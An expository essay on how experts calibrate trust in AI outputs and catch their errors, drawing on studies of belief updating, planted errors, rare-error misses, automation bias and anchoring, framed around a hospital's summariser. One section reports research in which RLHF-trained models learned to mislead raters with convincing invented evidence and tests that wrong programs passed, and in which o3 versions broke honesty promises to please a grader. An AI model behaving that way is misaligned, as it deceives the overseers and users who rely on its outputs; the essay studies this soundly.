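A person may learn how well a model does one task and then expect the same of it on others. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tested this with 240 adults in the United States. Each did ten rounds of three tasks, in varying order, with what appeared to be one AI assistant. The researchers scripted its answers to be right 30 percent of the time at finding grammar errors, 60 percent at planning trips and 90 percent at answering questions about pictures. In each round, participants chose whether to answer or let the assistant answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the assistant would be right next time.

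Participants who ended one task with an estimate 10 points higher began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat any such carry-over as irrational, which seems too strict, because if one system handles all three tasks, doing well at one could be some evidence that it will do well at another. The carry-over still misled participants in this experiment because accuracy differed so much from task to task. A hospital could have the same problem if its summariser came packaged with a tool that drafts letters. After months of good letters, physicians might expect good summaries before they had checked any.

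Participants also learned slowly within each task. Bayes' rule gives a standard for how far an estimate should move after each answer:

change = (f − m) / (n₀ + t)

In this formula, f is 1 if the assistant was right and 0 if it was wrong, m is the estimate before the answer, t is the number of answers seen so far, and n₀ is the number of earlier observations that the person's starting estimate counts as. Suppose a physician starts out 80 percent confident in a summariser, as if she had already seen ten summaries and eight were right. The first one she checks is wrong. Her confidence should change by (0 − 0.8)/(10 + 1), or about −7 points, to 73 percent. Participants changed their estimates by about half as much as the formula required, which would leave her at about 76 percent.

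When people learn slowly, those who start out hopeful keep over-trusting a poor model, and sceptics keep under-trusting a good one. Participants' starting points also varied with temperament. Their first estimates, made before they had seen the assistant do anything, were about 8 points higher for each extra point on a five-point scale of willingness to trust automation.

### Assistants that are consistently wrong

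Biswas and colleagues told participants the correct answer after every round. Outside an experiment, people often consult a model because they don't know the answer, and nobody tells them afterwards. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared the two situations in four experiments.

Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The advisor was usually a language model, GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth. The researchers told it which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the condition. In the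 fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer. If people had learned from the first four conversations, the advisor with the better record should have changed more minds in the fifth.

The table shows how often participants switched to the advisor's answer in that last conversation.

| Experiment | Told the correct answers? | Advisor | Always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
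|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Language model | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | Language model | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | Language model | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 | No | Language model | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 3 | Yes | One-line hint | 25% | not tested | 6% |
| 3 | No | One-line hint | 19% | not tested | 16% |
| 4 | Yes | Language model | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4 | Yes | Another participant | 51% | 45% | not tested |

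The overall level differs between experiments partly because they used different kinds of last question. In the first two experiments, it was one the participant felt unsure about. In the third, it was the one she had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the advisor always argued for a wrong answer. In the fourth, it was one she had answered confidently but was as likely to have gotten wrong as right.

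When participants learned the correct answers, they relied much less on an advisor that had always been wrong. Without that feedback, the advisor's record made no significant difference. The third experiment is the best evidence for this, because it assigned 420 students to the conditions at random, whereas the first two experiments ran at different times. Even with feedback, 61 percent of participants in the first experiment still followed an advisor that had been wrong four times out of four when they were unsure about a question.

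Reliance also started high. In the fourth experiment, 83 percent of people changed their minds in the first conversation where the language model disagreed with them, before it had any track record. People mostly lost trust when they saw it fail.

Participants without feedback could, to some extent, tell the advisor's true claims from its false ones. In the early conversations of the third experiment, when the advisor disagreed with them, they accepted 81 percent of its true claims and 48 percent of its false ones. Yet those who had resisted several false claims were no more cautious in the last conversation. They had not concluded from these errors that the advisor was unreliable. A physician could likewise correct a wrong dose in three summaries and still read the fourth no more carefully.

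### Would an expert do better?

Jones and colleagues found that people who rated themselves as more knowledgeable in physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade, but people who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade. These findings are weak evidence about professionals, because most participants were undergraduates and only 3 percent of the self-ratings were "advanced".

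The choice of questions also removed the main advantage an expert would have. The first four conversations covered two questions the participant had answered confidently and correctly, and two she had answered confidently but wrongly. An advisor that was always right and one that was always wrong therefore each agreed with her twice and disagreed twice. Without feedback, she could tell them apart only by the quality of their arguments.

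An expert's confident beliefs are right more often than that. Suppose a physician answers 90 percent of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. She will disagree with a model that is always right on 10 percent of them. She will disagree with a model that is always wrong on 90 percent, so she would notice within minutes that it was unreliable.

But few models on sale are always wrong. If a model errs on 4 percent of the questions, independently of her own mistakes, it will disagree with her on 13.2 percent (0.96 × 0.1 + 0.04 × 0.9 = 0.132). She would have to ask a great many questions to distinguish that from the 10 percent she would see with a perfect model. Her knowledge protects her from a terrible model but helps much less in distinguishing a good one from a perfect one. It helps even less with a stranger's record, since she has no prior belief about whether the patient is allergic to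 penicillin and so cannot disagree with the model's answer.

The experiments also differ from ordinary use. The advisor was trying to persuade, and participants earned nothing for being right and had only five short conversations. People might learn more over months of use, or when a patient's life depends on their being right. But more time does not help if they never find out the correct answers.

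### Conditions for learning from experience

Psychologists studied this problem in human experts long before language models existed. Daniel Kahneman had long documented errors of intuitive judgement, while Gary Klein had studied how experienced firefighters make good decisions in seconds. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they set out to map their disagreements and found that they largely agreed. They hold that intuition deserves confidence when the environment is regular enough to predict and the person has had the chance to learn its regularities. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that learning them requires immediate, accurate feedback.

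Nurses in neonatal intensive care had both recurring signs of infection to learn from and blood tests that soon showed whether they had been right. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the test came back positive, although at first they could not explain how.

Kahneman's own early work was the opposite case. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he interviewed candidates for officer training and felt he could foresee how each would do. Reports from the training school showed that his predictions were close to worthless, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate. He called this the illusion of validity, and it is a reason not to settle the hospital's question by asking physicians whether they feel they understand the summariser.

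It also matters which environment the expert has learned. A cardiologist recognises a summary that makes no medical sense because she has had years of feedback about hearts, but she has had no feedback about which true statements this particular model tends to leave out.

The settings in which people inspect models meet the two conditions to very different degrees.

| Setting | Is the model's behaviour regular? | Does the inspector soon learn the truth? |
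|---|---|---|
| Matching a target with interpretable sliders | Yes | Yes, continuously |
| Changing a test record whose contents she knows | Partly, and an update may alter it | Yes, for whatever she checks |
| Running code that a model wrote | Partly | Yes for crashes, often not for hidden faults |
| Looking up cases that a legal model cites | Partly | Yes, if she reads each case |
| Using summaries on the ward | Partly | Seldom |

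On the ward, physicians also get feedback mostly on the summaries they distrust. A physician who distrusts a summary opens the record and finds out whether she was right. If she accepts it, she usually learns nothing more. If the summary left out a penicillin allergy but the patient never needed penicillin, it would look to her like a success. A hundred such cases would make her more confident but no better at spotting omissions.

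The hospital could build the missing feedback into its trial. Before running the model on each of 40 test records with known allergies, it would ask the physician to predict whether the summary will mention the allergy, then show her the summary. This gives her practice under roughly the conditions that Kahneman and Klein describe, and it measures whether she is learning. If 36 of the 40 summaries mention the allergy, a physician who always predicts "yes" will be right 90 percent of the time, so only a higher score would show that she can tell when the model fails. With four failures, the test could detect only a large improvement. If physicians do no better than always guessing "yes", the hospital should rely on the measured omission rate rather than their sense of when to check.

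### Correcting a model's mistakes

Interaction can also lower trust in a model that has not become worse. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, had 153 people review 90 photographs in which a program had supposedly drawn boxes around human faces. The researchers had in fact drawn the boxes, with mistakes in 18 photographs. Over three rounds, the boxes' accuracy rose from 70 to 80 to 90 percent for some participants, stayed at 80 percent for others, and fell from 90 to 70 percent for the rest.

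Honeycutt and colleagues asked all participants to judge whether the program had marked each photograph correctly. In half the conditions, they also asked participants to correct the mistakes by deleting boxes or drawing new ones, and told them that the program would learn from these corrections between rounds. Participants who made corrections trusted the program less and thought it less accurate than those who did not, whether its accuracy rose, held steady or fell. The researchers had expected people to trust the program more if it seemed to improve in response to their corrections, and less if it did not.

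The effects were modest. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people remember the mistakes they correct because correcting them takes effort, while they spend little time on correct outputs. People who made corrections also had to wait 45 seconds between rounds, which may have irritated them. Both groups saw the same number of mistakes, so the difference in trust did not come from the evidence. The comparison doesn't show which group judged the program more accurately, but anyone who would have judged it accurately without making corrections will trust it too little after making them.

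When the researchers asked them directly, participants could tell whether the program had improved or deteriorated. But their final trust did not differ detectably between a program that had just been right 90 percent of the time and one that had just been right 70 percent of the time. That is reasonable for judging the program's performance on all 90 photographs, but the latest round is probably a better guide to how it will do on the next one.

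A hospital that asks physicians to correct faulty summaries could therefore make them distrust a summariser that works well for them, because a physician who corrects six summaries in an afternoon may not remember the 94 that needed no correction. The hospital needs the corrections to learn what goes wrong, but it should calculate the error rate from a count of all the summaries, including those nobody had to correct, and show physicians that count.

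## How many errors do experts catch?

How many of a summariser's mistakes reach a hospital's patients depends on how often it makes them and how many the physicians catch. Researchers measure the latter by planting errors.

### Planting errors

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, studied breast cancer screening at a hospital where about three mammograms in a thousand showed cancer. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with visible cancers and 50 normal ones, all under fictitious names and record numbers, to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists. Radiologists learned that a case was planted only if they tried to file an abnormal report on it. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers and raised false alarms on 20 percent of the normal cases.

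The hospital could copy most of this design. It would alter some summaries, mix them with others that somebody had checked against the record, and give both to physicians as ordinary work. It would need the checked summaries to measure false alarms. Evans and colleagues kept their planted cases out of official records, so no patient's care depended on one. A hospital that deleted an allergy from a real patient's summary would have to tell the physician before she prescribed anything.

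Planted errors can be either cruder or harder to spot than natural ones. Some of the 50 cancers came from mammograms that a radiologist had read as normal a year or two before the diagnosis, which probably made the set harder to detect than typical cancers.

Even realistic errors can mislead if the hospital plants them in the wrong proportions. The overall detection rate is

D = Σ w_k · d_k

where w_k is the share of errors that belong to type k and d_k is the detection rate for that type. Suppose physicians catch 80 percent of wrong doses and 30 percent of missing allergies. If the hospital plants equal numbers of each, it will measure a rate of 55 percent. But if nine in ten of the model's real errors are missing allergies, the rate in use will be 35 percent.

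Detection rates vary by type of error. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker found 60 percent of 90 mistakes planted in research papers, and did best on formulas and worst on cross-references. If the hospital knows how common each type is among real errors, it can measure detection separately for each type and weight the results accordingly. But it can only learn how common each type is from errors somebody has found, so any type that even careful readers overlook will be missing.

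### Specialists checking research reports

*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) used planted errors to test specialists on deep research reports, which are long documents with citations that an AI system writes after searching the literature. The specialists were doctoral students in fields such as public health and control theory. Each wrote six research questions on topics they had published on, then picked from the resulting reports the three they felt most confident about checking.

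The specialists judged about 40 claims per report, and the researchers already knew whether roughly a quarter of these were true or false. To make the false ones, the researchers studied mistakes in real reports and edited genuine sentences to contain similar mistakes. One edit swapped the findings of two papers on antibiotic resistance. Another changed a gene's frequency from about one in 1,000 bacterial cells to one in 300. A third turned one factor among several in language learning into the "primary factor". For the true claims, the researchers chose narrow statements and confirmed that the cited source supported them.

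The specialists knew the work contained hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them. They still judged only 60.8 percent of the known-answer claims correctly, despite high confidence in their verdicts.

That figure includes both detected errors and correct acceptances. Of the 143 known-answer claims, 120 were false, so someone who rejected everything would have scored 84 percent. The specialists judged 87 claims correctly, which means they caught between 53 and 73 percent of the false ones. The low end (64 of 120) assumes they accepted all 23 true claims, and the high end (87 of 120) assumes they rejected all 23.

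The specialists do not seem to have missed errors because they didn't know the subject. When the researchers later revealed the known-answer claims and how they had made them, the specialists agreed with 99.3 percent of the official verdicts. They could recognise an error once somebody pointed it out, but to find it themselves they had to locate the right paper and the right passage in it. Huang and colleagues report that a single difficult claim can take hours to check. The test covered 15 reports at three per person, which implies only five specialists.

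### Judging disputes with a verifier

Huang and colleagues then gave the specialists a verifier, an AI program that searches the literature and returns a verdict with reasons. When the verdict differed from the existing label, the specialist decided which had the better evidence. The researchers told the specialists that both the verdict and the label could be wrong.

They repeated this with two stronger verifiers. Accuracy on the known-answer claims rose from 60.8 percent in the first round, when the specialists worked alone, to 80.4, 85.3 and 90.9 percent in the three rounds of disputes. Those three rounds together took about half as much of the specialists' time as the first round.

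A specialist's improvement could come from judging the evidence well or from giving in to a better verifier. Huang and colleagues report how verdicts changed, and the totals match the first round of disputes.

| Specialist alone | Verifier | Specialist afterwards | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 44.8% |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 22.4% |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5.6% |
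| Right | Wrong | Right | 13.3% |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 2.8% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 11.2% |

Adding up the rows shows that the verifier alone was right on about 73 percent of the claims. Specialists would therefore have gained 12 points by always deferring to it. They actually gained nearly 20, so their own judgement about when to defer added about 8 points.

The experts were fairly good at resolving disagreements with the verifier. They initially disagreed with it on 44 percent of the claims, and their final verdicts were correct in 81 percent of those cases, compared with 63 percent for the verifier. They gave up a correct verdict in 17 percent of the disagreements where the verifier was wrong, and kept an incorrect one in 20 percent of those where it was right.

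The specialists corrected none of the claims that both they and the verifier had got wrong, because they went back only to claims in dispute. Even with perfect judgement, they would have reached only 89 percent after this round. To do better, they needed a verifier that found new evidence.

More of the later gain may therefore come from the specialists deferring to the verifier. The last verifier, built on GPT-5, scored 87.2 percent alone on the whole test set, but the specialists had revised some of the set's labels after reading the verifier's arguments, so the figure is hard to compare with their 90.9 percent. The specialists also reviewed the same claims several times, and no comparison group reviewed claims again without a verifier, so some of the improvement could have come from the extra time.

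For the hospital, the result suggests giving physicians specific discrepancies to check. A second program could compare each summary with the record and flag, for example, a penicillin allergy that is mentioned in note 14 but missing from the summary. A physician can check that omission in seconds.

### Wrong scores for teaching videos

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) planted errors in an AI system's scores for teaching videos. Twelve people with teaching experience watched 12 videos and scored each from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the system's score and reasons for each quality, rated how much they agreed, and could revise their own score. The researchers had replaced some of the system's scores with ones at least two points away. The instructions warned that the system could be wrong but did not mention these replacements.

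Dong and colleagues kept 26 planted errors after discarding unsuitable cases. They counted an error as caught if a rater chose one of the two lowest levels of agreement with the score. Raters caught 44 percent of the errors and wrongly flagged 10 percent of the sound scores. They caught 29 percent of the errors that were two points off and 55 percent of those that were four points off. They caught 51 percent of the undeserved praise and 40 percent of the undeserved criticism.

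Raters scored every video before they saw the system's score, and they seldom changed their own scores afterwards. They revised 21 percent after seeing a planted error and 17 percent after seeing a sound score. Dong and colleagues infer that experts often recognise a bad output without acting on it, but a rater who thinks the system is wrong has good reason to keep her own score. Because revisions were rare, most of the errors that raters overlooked did little damage.

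A physician on the ward usually lacks this protection because she reads the summary before she has formed any view of the patient. If she overlooks an error, she may come to believe it.

The 44 percent may overstate how well these raters would do with natural errors. Dong and colleagues kept only planted errors that a rater could verify from the video itself, without outside knowledge. One video also contained a natural error that did require outside knowledge. It placed the copying of DNA in the first stage of meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, when the copying happens before meiosis begins. The AI system flagged this error, but all 12 raters accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented on lacking the knowledge to judge it.

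### When errors become rare

Errors were common in both tests. About 40 percent of the claims the doctoral students judged were false, and the researchers had altered more than a quarter of the scores the teachers saw. A good summariser might omit an allergy in only one of a hundred summaries, and people miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare.

The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues first measured how often people miss rare targets in visual search. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that their participants missed 7 percent of targets when half the displays contained one, and 30 percent when only one display in a hundred did.

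Evans and colleagues found a similar gap among radiologists. Nine months after the clinical part of their study, six of the 14 radiologists read the same 100 mammograms in one sitting, knowing that it was an experiment. Half of the cases now showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 12 percent of the cancers, compared with 30 percent in the clinic. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed. Their false alarm rate was also higher, at 27 percent compared with 20 percent, though that difference could be due to chance.

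Signal detection theory can separate a loss of sensitivity from a greater reluctance to report. Its usual measures are

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where H is the detection rate, F is the false-alarm rate, and z converts a rate into standard deviations of a normal curve. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a higher c means more reluctance. The clinic's rates of 70 and 20 percent give a d′ of 1.37 and a c of 0.16. The laboratory's 88 and 27 percent give 1.79 and −0.28. On these rough figures, radiologists in the clinic were both more reluctant to report a cancer and worse at telling cancers from normal tissue.

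Rarity may not explain the whole difference, because the clinic and the laboratory differed in other ways. Evans and colleagues reasonably argue that radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where they believed the patients were real. But interruptions and a heavy workload could also have made them miss more there.

Some reluctance is sensible when errors are rare. An inspector who wants to keep expected losses low should report an error only if what she sees is at least β times as likely in a faulty output as in a sound one:

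β = [(1 − p) / p] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

Here p is the share of outputs with an error. Suppose missing an error is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. If half of the summaries contain an error, β is 0.01, and the physician should report almost anything that looks odd. If one summary in a hundred contains an error, β is about 1, and if one in a thousand does, β is about 10. A physician who correctly judges that the summariser has improved should therefore demand more evidence before she reports an error, and she will miss a larger share of the remaining errors.

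People also search less carefully when they expect to find nothing. They may give up sooner, and *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most misses of rare targets to drifting attention. Adding readers does not necessarily help. In one study in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people labelling data in which 10 percent of items were targets missed more than half of the targets, and pooling their labels raised the miss rate. If five independent readers each miss a target 55 percent of the time, a majority of them will miss it 59 percent of the time. Readers who combine their verdicts on rare errors should probably look again whenever any one of them objects.

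Tests of the rare-target effect on AI outputs are scarcer. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer instead of a person. The reviewer looked up more figures in company accounts when the researchers told it that errors were more common. This result concerns effort and is not direct evidence about people. The evidence on human readers comes mostly from images, and comparing a summary with a record is a different task from glancing at an X-ray. I would be surprised if a physician making that comparison were immune to the effect, but we can't assume that her miss rate would rise by the same amount.

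*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues from the rare-target effect that checking a model's output can take more effort as the model becomes more accurate. That may be true of the effort per error found, but at the miss rates Wolfe and colleagues measured, fewer errors would still get through with a better model. If 500 of 1,000 summaries each contained an error and physicians missed 7 percent of the errors, they would miss 35. If only 10 summaries contained an error and physicians missed 30 percent, they would miss three. The number of missed errors could still rise if the hospital used the better model far more often. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of an agency that approves 50 percent more harmful applications because its error rate halves while its applications triple.

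Rarity also complicates planting errors, because each planted error makes errors less rare. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for a letter T among Ls, and one display in ten contained a T. Adding 50 displays that contained a T, each followed by feedback, helped the students find more Ts in the ordinary displays, with hardly any false alarms. When the students had to look for both T and O, the benefit depended on how often each letter appeared in the added displays. A further experiment suggested that the students improved because targets seemed more common, and that feedback alone did not explain the improvement.

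A hospital that plants many missing allergies may therefore make its physicians better at finding them, and so measure a higher detection rate than usual. To measure the usual rate, it should plant errors as sparingly as Evans and colleagues did, whose cases raised the frequency of cancer only from about 0.3 to 1 percent. To improve the rate, it should plant more errors, of many kinds, and keep doing so.

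### Errors that survive training on approval

The errors that remain in a better model may also be harder to see. Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developers adjust the language model so that its outputs earn higher predicted ratings. Because only the errors that raters notice lower the ratings, training can remove those errors and leave the ones raters miss.

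*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two small models of the time. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote short programs. Raters had three minutes to judge an answer and could consult the passage. For a program, they had ten minutes and could run it on their own test cases. The table shows how often they accepted wrong outputs, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

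| Task | What the training rewarded | Wrong outputs accepted before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | Predicted ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions about a passage | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' real accuracy barely improved, and the raters spent at least as long on the later outputs as on the earlier ones. After training, the models' arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and the evidence they invented was more convincing. Their wrong programs became harder to read but often passed every test the rater wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, wrong outputs misled people far less often, so the flawed reward was probably the cause.

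The raters were experienced readers and student programmers working under time pressure, and the models are now very old. The acceptance rates are therefore little guide to how a specialist with plenty of time would judge a current model's outputs. The mechanism could still operate wherever developers reward outputs that hurried raters approve.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained copies of each version on invented documents. One set of documents described an automatic grader, a program that scores a model's outputs, that rewarded finishing the task, and company leaders who preferred honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking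 a promise to be honest.

A late version of the model broke the promise 87 percent of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9 percent of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent, so the model's beliefs about its grader came to affect its behavior much more over the course of training. In other tests, on coding style, later versions also tended more to follow the grader's preferences over those of users or developers.

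Højmark and colleagues did not measure whether people caught fewer errors, and safety training might have changed the results. But a model that optimises for its grader's approval will produce what looks right to the grader, even when it is wrong. If the graders of a medical summariser never opened the allergy list, reporting allergies correctly would not improve such a model's grades.

If the hospital plants errors by deleting allergies at random, they may be easier to catch than the model's own omissions, because training may have favoured omissions that people overlook. The hospital can match the real difficulty more closely by collecting mistakes that the model made and at least one physician accepted, much as Evans and colleagues included cancers that an earlier reader had passed as normal. A set of only these mistakes would be too hard, so the hospital should mix them with errors that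 physicians caught, in the proportions in which a full comparison with the records finds them.

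## Why do experts accept wrong outputs after checking them?

A physician can notice that a model's summary conflicts with her own memory and accept the summary even though her memory is correct. Suppose she remembers from an earlier visit that a patient is allergic to penicillin, but the summary lists "no known drug allergies" and links to a note in the record. She concludes that she must be thinking of someone else, and prescribes penicillin.

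A test with planted errors would not distinguish the physician who noticed a discrepancy but gave way from a colleague who noticed nothing, since both accepted a wrong summary. The hospital needs to tell them apart because they need different help. The colleague needs more time or a list of discrepancies to look at, while the physician needs a better way to settle the discrepancy she found.

### Two rates of reliance

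Researchers can separate the two failures by recording an expert's answer before she sees the model's and again afterwards. The model's advice matters most when exactly one of them is right at first, and there are two such situations, each with its own rate:

A = wrong answers she changed to the model's right answer / all cases where she was wrong and the model was right

K = right answers she kept / all cases where she was right and the model was wrong

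Relative AI reliance (A) is how often an expert adopts the model's advice when it is correct, and relative self-reliance (K) is how often she keeps her own correct answer when the advice is wrong. Ideally, both would be 100 percent. An expert who always follows the model has an A of 100 percent and a K of zero, and one who always ignores it has the reverse.

The effect on her accuracy also depends on how often each situation arises:

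change in accuracy = a · A − b · (1 − K)

Suppose an expert adopts the model's answer in 65 percent of the cases where she is wrong and the model is right, and keeps her own answer in 65 percent of the cases where she is right and the model is wrong. If the first kind of case makes up 20 percent of the total and the second 5 percent, the model's advice raises her accuracy by about 11 points. If a worse model reverses those shares, the same habits lower her accuracy by about 4 points.

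A very accurate model may do little harm even when experts sometimes defer to it. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the model's prediction was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. In 12 of those 120, it reports harm because the pathologist adopted the wrong prediction.

### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

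In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured both rates with CORA, a system that answers questions about skin disease. CORA searches clinical guidelines and a textbook for relevant passages, then searches up to twice more if it rates them insufficient. A language model answers from those passages and cites the ones it used. The study used Llama-4 Scout, which a clinic could run on its own computers but is much less capable than current models.

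Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering a question alone, they saw CORA's answer and the cited passages, with the relevant sentences highlighted. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own answer. Nobody told them whether they had been right.

The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 percent to 82.6 percent. Thirty-seven physicians improved and one did worse. Over 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. The two rates were almost equal overall, but they depended heavily on whether the physician thought at least one citation supported CORA's answer.

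| Physician's view of the citations | Adopted CORA's right answer when wrong at first | Kept own right answer when CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supports CORA | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |
| All decisions | 110 of 171 (64.3%) | 31 of 48 (64.6%) |

Physicians almost always kept their own answer when they saw no support for a wrong one, but when they did see support, they gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues think many of the passages in these cases were about the right disease or drug but lacked the fact that would settle the question.

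Their further claim that no source could truly support a wrong answer may hold for exam questions, but it doesn't hold for patient records. A note from 2019 may read "no known drug allergies" while a note from 2022 records a reaction to penicillin. A summary that reports no known drug allergies and cites the 2019 note matches its source but is wrong about the patient.

The 15 physicians who switched acted reasonably. The table includes 144 decisions in which either the physician or CORA was right, but not both, and a citation seemed to support CORA. CORA was right in 121 of them, so a physician who knew only this would do well to switch every time. Even when no citation seemed to support it, CORA was right in 50 of 75 decisions. The physicians kept 61 wrong answers when CORA had the right one, so they lost more correct answers by trusting it too little than by trusting it too much. Someone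 who cares mainly about not making a patient worse might still be more concerned about the right answers that physicians changed to wrong ones.

The difference between 8 of 23 and 23 of 25 is large but based on 48 decisions. Chanda and colleagues give a plausible range of 17 to 53 percent for the lower rate. They also did not assign supportive and unsupportive citations at random. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so a physician who was already losing confidence in her own answer may have been more inclined to find support for CORA's. In that case, her doubt would explain both why she rated the passages as supportive and why she switched to CORA's answer.

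No group of physicians reviewed the questions a second time without CORA, so some of the changes may have come from reconsidering. Of the 23 spoiled answers, 17 came from questions that CORA got wrong. In the other six cases, physicians abandoned a right answer that CORA had also given, perhaps because of second thoughts or a misclick. Physicians therefore spoiled about 1 percent of the 473 right answers that CORA had also given, compared with 35 percent of the 48 that it contradicted. Disagreement may itself prompt second thoughts, but random changes of mind are unlikely to account for much of the difference.

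### Training and experience

A hospital might hope to prevent this by teaching its physicians how language models fail. The most direct evidence on whether such training works is a randomised trial in Pakistan by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

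Physicians given the unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9 percent on diagnostic reasoning, and those given the altered ones averaged 73.3 percent, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Since only half of the second group's cases contained errors, the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 percent of participants consulted the recommendations, so the effect on those who read a wrong one may have been larger still.

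The trial shows that wrong advice can still mislead physicians after 20 hours of training. It doesn't show whether the training helped, because every participant had received it. There was also no group working without AI. On the three altered cases, one group received wrong advice and the other received GPT-4o's normal advice, so the gap between the groups reflects both the harm of bad advice and the benefit of good advice. Physicians did not record an answer before consulting the model, so we can't tell how many gave up a correct diagnosis and how many never had one.

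Clinical experience seems to help more, though not enough to rely on. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, giving the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent.

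Experienced physicians did better in a study of skin diagnosis. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu et al., 2025) tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians with an AI that diagnosed skin conditions and explained its diagnoses in various ways. According to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, published by the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, explanations written by a language model raised lay people's accuracy by about 13 percent when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21 percent when it was wrong. The physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced physicians did.

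Ordinary practice may also differ from experiments that contain many wrong suggestions. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* examined whether physicians in a real-world trial had copied a chatbot's assessments. A program could not distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who did not, which suggests that they did not copy wholesale. But if the chatbot was usually right, its assessments would resemble what physicians write anyway, and a few wrong ones that physicians adopted could go unnoticed among thousands of ordinary notes.

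### Moving part of the way

In a multiple-choice test, a physician either switches to the model's answer or does not. When the output is a number, she can also move her estimate part of the way towards it without deciding to accept it. Psychologists call this anchoring.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they judged the same images again with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had only ten seconds each for half the images. The AI was a cell-detection program, not a generative model, and it was highly accurate on only about half the images.

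A simple way to describe the result is to treat the final estimate as a weighted average:

final estimate = (1 − w) × own first estimate + w × AI's estimate

The weight w is 0 if the expert ignored the AI and 1 if she copied it. Rosbach and colleagues fitted separate weights of 0.55 for the expert's first estimate and 0.44 for the AI's.

Such a shift can change a decision. Laboratories need at least 25 percent tumour cells for direct DNA sequencing, because with fewer the test may miss a mutation. Suppose a pathologist correctly estimates 20 percent and the AI estimates 40. With a w of 0.44, she would reject the AI's number but still raise her own estimate to about 29 percent, and so send off a sample with too few tumour cells.

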